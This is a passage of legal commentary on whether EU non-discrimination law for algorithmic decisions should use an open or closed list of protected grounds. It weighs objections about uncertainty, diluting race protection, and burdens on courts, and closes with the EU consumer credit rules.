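Before building a model, a company needs to know which features it may use, and an open-ended clause does not specify them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that their system offers less certainty than a closed list, but reply that the listed grounds still give guidance and that case law will add more. Companies already face some of this uncertainty, because any neutral feature may turn out to disadvantage a protected group and need a justification. The uncertainty would still be a problem in the early years, when there would be few judgments to consult.

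Another worry is that if browser users can complain of discrimination, racial discrimination might come to seem like one consumer grievance among many, and equality bodies might have less time for it. The European Court of Human Rights partly avoids this by reviewing distinctions based on ethnicity much more strictly than most others. Keeping the existing directives also helps, because they allow hardly any justifications for direct race discrimination. The objection would be much stronger if a legislature replaced them with one general clause.

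Recognising combined grounds does not carry the same risk of weakening the listed grounds. A Black woman who sues as a Black woman relies on race and sex, which are both already on the list.

The concern that a fully open list would burden courts repeats the "Pandora's box" objection from *DeGraffenreid*. Judges might have to examine slightly different taxes on different types of car. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that a closed list spares courts such cases, but reply that apparently trivial cases can help courts discover a more serious pattern. Courts also seem more likely to see too few cases than too many, because hardly anyone will sue over a slightly higher insurance premium, and most people will never learn that the letter in their address raised it.

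The EU's new consumer credit rules will test these predictions. They combine the Charter's semi-closed list, which includes property and social origin, with an open defence based on objective criteria. This is close to the system Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend, and it will apply to lenders, who have good reasons to ask how much money people have.
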